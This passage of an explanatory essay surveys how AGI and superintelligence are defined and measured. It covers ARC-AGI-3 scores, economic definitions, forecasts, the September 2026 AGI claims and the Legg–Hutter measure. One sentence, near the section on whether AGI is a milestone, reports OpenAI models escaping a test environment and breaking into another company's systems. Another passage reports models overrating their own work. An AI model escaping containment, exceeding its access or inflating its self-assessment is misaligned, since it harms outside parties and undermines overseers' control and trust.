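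This baseline is easier to beat than the "skilled adults" of Levels of AGI, but the requirement to do well on every faculty partly offsets this. Few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. They are related, so the true share is higher, but it is certainly well under half.

Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. When they announced the framework in March 2026, they named the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties, which include some of the abilities an employer would most want to know about, such as whether a system notices its own mistakes. Burnell and colleagues stress that even a complete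 profile would not replace a trial on the actual job.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, would instead measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a skill it does not have. A high score on a familiar task may only show that the system has had a lot of practice, and developers can provide more practice by adding data and computing. ARC Prize, which organizes the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

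The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a picture before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new picture. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 percent. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved without training. The winning program in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of them. The press release from the following year's winners, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that the winner reached 91.25 percent and four teams scored above 85.

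ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The organizers compare the AI with the second-best of ten first-time players, so the standard is a good player rather than a typical one. For each level, they divide the number of actions that person needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1 percent, and an AI that beats the person gets no bonus.

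Every leading model scored below 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it launched. This extreme unevenness in capability lasted into the summer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics.

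Part of the explanation was the test setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8 percent under those conditions and 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the reasoning between steps and summarized older material instead of cutting it off. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind, provided that all customers can use them and testers report them, but ruled out software built specifically for the test.

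GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger difference in September. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. When ARC Prize let it keep its reasoning state, it scored 99.9 percent, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The standard score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, while the score never fell below 96.7 percent when the model kept its reasoning state.

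ARC Prize reports both of Astra's scores and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. There is a good case for treating the higher score as Astra's real one. The people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a model that keeps its reasoning is in a more similar position. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system also supports using the higher score. But reasoning kept during a game is closer to working memory than to the long-term storage on which GPT-5 scored zero, and the result does not show that Astra would remember the game a week later.

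The choice of setup can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent. But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 percent for Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

Astra also played efficiently. With its reasoning kept, on 96 percent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. In its notes, it reduced each game to a compact code of objects, rules and planned moves. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

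This is strong evidence about learning within the games, but weaker evidence of human-like efficiency in general. The count of actions leaves out everything Astra learned in training and the computing it used between moves. People also bring years of experience to the games, and there is no agreed way to compare that experience with Astra's training.

Practice with similar games may also have helped the newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5, which had taken the ARC-AGI-3 record with 30.2 percent in July, improved much less on Ning's games. It worked out the rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than an older Claude model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits with training on puzzles of the same genre.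 This was one small test, and Astra has since overtaken Opus 5, but the same doubt applies to any model built after the format became public.

ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and again after Astra's result, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of ordinary life lacks. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests and found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities they cover. It also cautions against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, an internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Astra only formalized and verified it.

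The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months, so the organizers need a new version. They plan a fourth for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

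## Economic definitions and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Puzzles and mental tests measure abilities, but employers and governments mostly want to know what work a machine can take over. Several definitions of AGI address this directly. The most influential, in OpenAI's charter of April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

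### Definitions based on work and effects

The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. It also does not exclude physical work, so a system without a robot body might not qualify however well it reasons. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the charter with Google's definition, under which AI only has to match people at most cognitive tasks and need not do physical work. A program that equaled the average accountant, lawyer and programmer would come much closer to meeting Google's definition than OpenAI's.

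OpenAI also defines AGI more loosely, as systems that are generally smarter than humans (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in the Australian magazine Information Age which humans this definition refers to and what the systems must be smarter at.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more exact test. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Under this weighting, highly paid jobs count for more. Suppose a town has 80 care workers who earn $30,000 each and 20 lawyers who earn $150,000 each. The lawyers earn $3 million of the $5.4 million total, or 56 percent. An AI that employers would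 hire only as a lawyer would meet Mann's standard, although it could not do four fifths of the town's jobs.

Johnson objects that economic value depends on labor markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that it leaves out much of the worth of care and ethical judgment. Wages also change as AI spreads. If AI makes translation almost free, translation drops out of the total of valuable work, and AI's share of the rest may fall even though its abilities have not. A fixed list of jobs and wages from a particular year would solve this, but the charter has none.

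Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, describes HLMI in two ways. In one place it means machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, and in another it means machines that outperform people at every task. A system could meet the easier standard decades before the harder one. (Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers then checked it.)

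Forecasters often define transformative AI by its economic effect rather than by any particular ability, taking it to mean AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. Annual growth would rise from 3 percent to 30 percent, for example, and the economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23. A collection of narrow systems could in principle have this effect, while a general system that few people used would not. The RAND review therefore separates the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people widely use it and when society measurably changes. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

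### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft gave the definition of AGI legal force. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the companies needed a way to tell whether it had.

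Under their 2023 agreement, the news site The Information reported, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to verify than general intelligence, but it depends on the business as well as the technology. OpenAI could have met the threshold with a system that had stopped improving, if enough customers signed up, or missed it with a far better system if competitors forced prices down. The threshold was also open to dispute, since OpenAI might have claimed that a system was *able* to earn $100 billion before it had done so. Fletcher and Khan add that a contractual threshold can reward a company for postponing AGI or for keeping its meaning vague.

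In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel confirmed AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that revenue sharing would also last until then, and that Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

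The panel never had to decide. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* adds that Microsoft no longer gives OpenAI 20 percent of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on its cloud service. None of these terms depends on AGI, so Microsoft lost nothing when OpenAI's president said four months later that AGI had arrived.

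### Forecasts with different targets

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and co-founded Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental task people can typically do. He provisionally estimates a 65% chance that it will arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, reserves "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive Einstein's general theory of relativity. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026).

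The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting other events.

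| Target | Forecast | When forecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | 65 percent chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Full range of human cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | Within two to three years | October 2026 |
| AGI under the rules of the forecasting site Metaculus | Median of about 2033 | Early 2026 |
| Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | April and May 2026 |
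| HLMI | Even chance by 2047 | 2023 |
| Full automation of labor | Even chance by 2116 | 2023 |

Legg's forecast and the institute's panel's are compatible. A system could match ordinary people at ordinary mental work in 2027 and still do worse than the best tenth of patent lawyers in 2047. Requiring a system to beat the standard in every occupation also makes the date later, because one that did so in 499 out of 500 would not qualify. The numbers also differ in kind, since Legg's is the chance of an event before a certain date, while the panel's dates leave out the possibility that the event never happens this century. The panel also answered before Astra's release.

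Definitions explain less of the gap between the panel and Hassabis. A system with every human mental ability, including the ability to rediscover general relativity, would be at least as hard to build as one that matches a very good professional. Yet Hassabis expects the first about 20 years before the panel's median dates for the second, so they seem to disagree about the technology itself.

Small changes in a question's wording can also shift a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation of labor only by 2116. HLMI meant machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation meant they could do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. Both questions asked respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, so the gap can't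 be explained by the time needed for deployment, as the RAND review suggests at one point. The 69-year gap therefore looks like an effect of wording, which is a good reason not to trust the exact year in any such forecast.

People disagree about how fast AI will improve even when they agree on what the target means. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations.

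### The claims of September 2026

Brockman announced the "AGI era" at Astra's launch on September 3 without naming a test for it. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that it had not happened that way. He now thinks the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross most people's threshold.

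Brockman's main evidence was that Astra can operate ordinary software through a screen, as a person does, so programmers no longer have to connect it to each program separately. This ability does make a system more general, but Astra scored lower on it than on advanced mathematics. AGI Society gives OpenAI's own figures as 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

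Agents now write notes to themselves and read them later. In the interview, Brockman treated it as a detail whether a system remembers this way or by changing its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage in their AGI scoring, would treat the notes as a workaround. Anyone who agrees with Brockman can set aside one of the main reasons for thinking that AI falls short of AGI.

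On September 6, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang promised 400,000 more GPUs, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day.

Huang did not define AGI either. In March, he had made the same claim on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI able to build a technology company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang accepted this definition but added that the company need not keep its value. This is a strange test, since a system could pass with one lucky app, or could do every office job well and still fail because it never founded a company.

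Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, answered within hours that Huang had offered neither evidence nor definitions. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, and so did OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was more or less here. These incentives are a reason to check claims that AGI has arrived, but they don't make those claims false.

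In August 2025, before it assessed Astra, the consulting firm Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached the lowest of four stages. Astra wrote its own software tools during a game, but it lost what it had learned when the run ended. However, Forrester's lowest stage only requires a system to work well within a specific domain under close supervision, which is close to what most people mean by narrow AI.

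The AGI Society found no test for AGI that the field accepts, so someone who wanted to declare or deny that AGI has arrived could easily choose a test that supports their view. The Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, when Alan Turing suggested asking whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. The employment test measures how many ordinary human jobs a machine can do acceptably. The coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Astra cannot attempt because it has no body.

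### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In December 2024, Marcus had already published a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it cannot, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

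By their account, ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two require an expert and four are at the limit of human ability. The ten are:

- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
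- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The rules are fairly generous to AI. A panel of judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as building one would take modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they may not use ten completely separate systems.

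Passing eight tasks is still much harder than matching an educated adult. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would pass six and need two more from the hardest group. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, yet very few such adults could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Forrester has a point that some of the tasks describe superintelligence. Marcus also helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require winning prizes or producing masterpieces.

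Shortly after Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem shared his post on a physics forum. Marcus's statement was a cautious one about what people had demonstrated, and the judges had not ruled on any task. Some of the tasks now look within reach. Astra has learned unfamiliar games efficiently, and it put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. To pass the task on proofs, it would have to do the same for 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Marcus predicted more broadly that Astra would do best where a computer can verify the answer and would have many problems with open-ended work.

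### A trial at one employer

Hong tested that prediction in a November 2026 trial at Epoch AI. People graded six leading models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, and no model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

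On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This last fault is especially serious because it means an employer cannot rely on the model to check its own work.

A score of 82 percent does not mean that a model can do 82 percent of an employee's job. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, a staff member asked AI to write a post, and colleagues gave two rounds of comments. The result had so many problems that the staff member would have preferred to start over. An AI agent also tried to move a finished article onto two websites. It transferred part of the article to one of them but handled the footnotes badly. The staff member gave AI an even chance of managing the transfer by mid-2028 and of writing a usable post by late 2028 or early 2029, but did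 not expect to lose the job by then.

Epoch AI is one small employer that does unusually demanding work, so its trial cannot show how AI would do at most economically valuable work. The trial is still better evidence than a benchmark on whether AI meets the charter's definition, and it counts against Brockman's view. Nobody knows how far the result extends to other work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

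### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the argument over whether AGI has arrived is misplaced. Their 2025 essay for AI as Normal Technology responds to people who considered OpenAI's o3 model to be AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see whether it worked and it had an immediate effect on the war and on world politics. They argue that AGI has neither property.

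People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they have to define it by what a system can do. The effects also depend on how people and institutions use the system, so nobody can tell when a system is released whether it will transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. They imagine a much-improved o3 that downloads a chess program whenever someone wants to play chess. It would be superhuman at chess and many other tasks, and might meet some definitions of AGI, but would still fail badly at much real work.

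They expect no sudden effects because businesses take decades to adopt a new technology and people move to tasks machines cannot yet do. They also do not expect the first country with AGI to dominate the others for long. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so its secrets spread quickly. A declaration of AGI should therefore change nothing for businesses, governments or safety.

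The events of September 2026 mostly fit this prediction. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent. Companies that depend heavily on OpenAI did better, with CoreWeave up 15 percent, but an analyst told Roytburg that this was because of Astra's lead over its rivals. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates are a better guide than share prices. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates rise. By Halperin's rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, and annual growth of 10 percent would put them near 10 percent. Rates have risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra added little. Both share prices and interest rates reflect investors' expectations, which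 can be wrong.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some thresholds matter before a technology has spread and industries have reorganized around it. OpenAI delayed Astra's release for more safety testing because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

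Automated AI research would be a more consequential threshold. A laboratory that could hand nearly all of its research to AI would develop, own and use the system itself, so it would not have to wait for other businesses to adopt it. If that research produced better AI researchers, progress could speed up at once, although shortages of computing power might limit the gain. Anthropic already treats autonomous AI research as a reason for stronger safety measures. The RAND review suggests that governments reconsider their longer timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research.

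This reply does not make AGI a useful milestone, because a system could automate AI research while remaining poor at law or teaching, and it could pass many of the proposed tests of AGI without being able to run a research program. Automated research would also be hard for outsiders to detect. The RAND review recommends that laboratories measure it in a standard way and share the results, but predicts that competition will make them reluctant.

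## How superintelligence is defined and what limits it

The first well-known definition of superintelligence already included automated research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his forecast that such a machine would probably be built within the twentieth century.

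The argument compares the machine with one person at a time, but people design machines in teams. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) noted that a new chip took about 400 engineers. A machine better than any one of them might still design worse chips than all of them together.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. His definition excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but are worse than a person at many other things, such as holding a conversation.

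Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, so that groups can also qualify. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide, summarizes them. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a person can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A chemical reaction that takes a day would seem to it to last 27 years, so it would spend a lot of time waiting.

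A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing person or organization. It does best on work that divides easily into parts. Ten people searching the internet for one fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time.

Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times the Earth's population, where 700,000 scientists of Einstein's caliber would be alive at once. A member of the reading group doubted that having more scientists helps this much. The member estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Poor organization of science would also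 fit the figures, and machines that share information better might avoid that problem. But if the easy discoveries are gone, any form of superintelligence will face harder ones.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and much smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. This form is the hardest to define because nobody has met an example. It differs from human intelligence in more than speed. A person with enough paper could work through any computer program by hand, but they wouldn't live long enough to finish, and they could follow the steps without understanding the result.

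### Outperforming thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues set a standard for ASI high enough to cover both individuals and groups. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI must reliably do better than this group on virtually any problem people care about, in perhaps a tenth of the time. If the group had 30,000 members, the system would have about a year to beat 300,000 person-years of work.

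The comparison has to fix the experts' tools, because otherwise the standard would rise every time AI gave people a better tool. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI, let it solve the problem and count the solution as a human achievement. Experts with 2010 technology could not build one within ten years.

Nobody can run this test. Mathematical problems that stayed open through the 2010s offer a rough substitute, because an AI system that solves one in a few days has done something specialists failed to do in a decade. However, few of these problems had close to 30,000 people working on them, and success in mathematics would not show that a system could run a company or plan a vaccination campaign.

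Genewein and colleagues also consider a test of "human obsolescence", which a system passes if it does equally well with or without the help of a large group of people. A system can surpass people well before it passes this test. In chess, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years afterwards a strong player working with a program could beat a program alone.

This second standard could be much higher, because people might still contribute something to very powerful systems. Genewein and colleagues prefer the first. They add that even if people could no longer improve an ASI's reasoning, people would still have to direct it toward results they find worthwhile.

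### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that did not depend on people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express it as a sum over every environment *μ* in a set *E*:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The agent, *π*, is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person. An environment, *μ*, such as a maze or a game of chess, responds to each action with new information and a reward. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards total at most 1. *V* measures the agent's success in an environment by the total reward it can expect there. *K* is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra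 bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−*K*).

If one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns 0.9 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.0009. An agent that earns 0.2 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.025, about 28 times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue, a computer that can play only chess, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

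The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Intelligence tests are weak support for the appeal because people wrote them, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on human ideas of intelligence.

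A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more probable, and it revises these probabilities after each observation. It then considers all the futures that each action could lead to and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because the score is a weighted total across environments, other agents can still do better than AIXI in some of them.

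Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Both require *K*, and finding the shortest program that describes an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general method can tell them apart from programs that eventually finish. Even if *K* were known, considering every possible future would take far too much computing. Approximations are possible but difficult. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test, a task they call "not straightforward". Genewein and colleagues add that the simplest approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in intelligence.

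Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, cite the measure as a reason to treat intelligence as a continuum, with no exact line at AGI or ASI. The measure supports this view in one respect, because it gives every agent a number and nothing in the formula makes the human level a ceiling or a natural stopping point.

But the formula does not show where people rank on the scale. Legg and Hutter thought a person might not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialized for the human senses. Two agents can also swap ranks if the tester measures *K* with a different kind of computer.

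The score may also barely change when a system becomes much more useful. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 1 in 10^301. Most office jobs would probably take far more bits than that, so learning one would add almost nothing to the score. Genewein and colleagues do not apply the measure literally, and they suggest that one could limit it to tasks of human interest, though it would then lose many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees. A continuous scale also does not rule out a plateau, because each further step could take more resources than the last, and a given method of building AI could stop working at any point.

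### What machines gain from better hardware

A better case for intelligence far above the human level comes from the differences between computers and brains. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power:

- They take in and produce information quickly. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can reason faster, or consider more possibilities at once.
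- They can hold far more in working memory, and they already memorize large parts of the internet.
- They can move to a faster or more efficient computer.
- Their operators can copy them exactly, along with everything they have learned, and can pause or restore the copies.
- Copies can share what they learn, so the experience of one can improve them all.

AI systems differ most from people in that they can be copied. A firm that needs ten more human tax accountants has to wait for people to train, each starting from nothing, while a firm with a good AI accountant would only need more computing power to run ten more copies. However, copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking one another's work might catch few errors.

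Computers' speed advantage over brains is easy to exaggerate. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second at most. The ratio is more than ten million to one, but brains make up for slow parts by using about 100 billion of them at once. Bostrom estimated in 1998 that a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. Besides having faster parts, a computer has to match that total before it can think like a person but faster.

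Fast communication may also have drawbacks. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence points out that people can compute far more than they can communicate. He later argued that this bottleneck forces people to form deep models of the world and one another, and that machines that exchange data freely may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to learn human abstractions to some degree, but they are unsure whether this is enough.

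### Limits on any intelligence

Physics limits how fast any machine can compute, how much information it can store in a given space with a given amount of energy, and how little energy it can use to erase information. Present computers are so far from these limits that the limits don't help predict when AI progress will slow. The speed of light matters sooner, because a signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel around the Earth's surface to the opposite side, which would seem like 11 minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed.

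The work needed to solve some problems also grows faster than hardware can improve. Suppose a government wants the best combination from a list of possible projects, and the only known method is to try every combination. Each extra project doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more projects in the same time. Which problems require this much work is partly conjecture. AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even where such a limit holds, it usually applies to the worst cases, and finding a good approximate answer may take little computation.

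The time experiments take is probably a more important limit in practice. If doctors need to know how patients are doing five years after a treatment, the trial takes five years, however quickly a machine designs it and analyzes the results. A simulation can replace the trial only if it is precise enough, and nobody can yet simulate a human body, an economy or a society that well.

This limit conflicts with the definition of ASI, which requires tenfold speed on virtually every task. No system could complete a ten-year study of aging in one year, so the requirement cannot apply to such work. It makes sense for mathematics, programming, and the thinking involved in experimental science. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the known limits do not settle whether an ASI could cure aging or restore the climate.

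### Expert level in every field

Genewein and colleagues define AGI against the median person and ASI against the work of thousands of experts. A system that performed at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would fall in the wide gap between the two. The researchers say such a system would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence, but they do not discuss it further. It would not meet Good's definition or Bostrom's from 1998, which both require a machine to be far better than the best people.

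No one has ever been an expert in every field. If each field takes ten years to master, someone who starts at 20 can master four or five before retiring. People therefore work in groups, and some of their mistakes happen because no one understands the whole job. A town planning a flood barrier needs hydrologists, engineers, ecologists, lawyers and accountants. A single system with all of their knowledge could detect that the cheapest design breaks a conservation law before anyone spent months on the drawings.

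If AI stopped at the Expert level, which Morris and colleagues put at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, expert advice could become common in places that have few experts now. The effect on research is harder to predict. The best specialists would still outperform such a system in their own fields, but it might make discoveries they miss because the necessary facts are scattered across several disciplines. Many copies working together might also achieve more than one copy could alone.

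Real systems may never pass through this stage so neatly. If AI's abilities stay as uneven as they are now, a system that reaches expert level in its weakest field will already be far beyond any expert in its strongest ones.

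## What could halt progress

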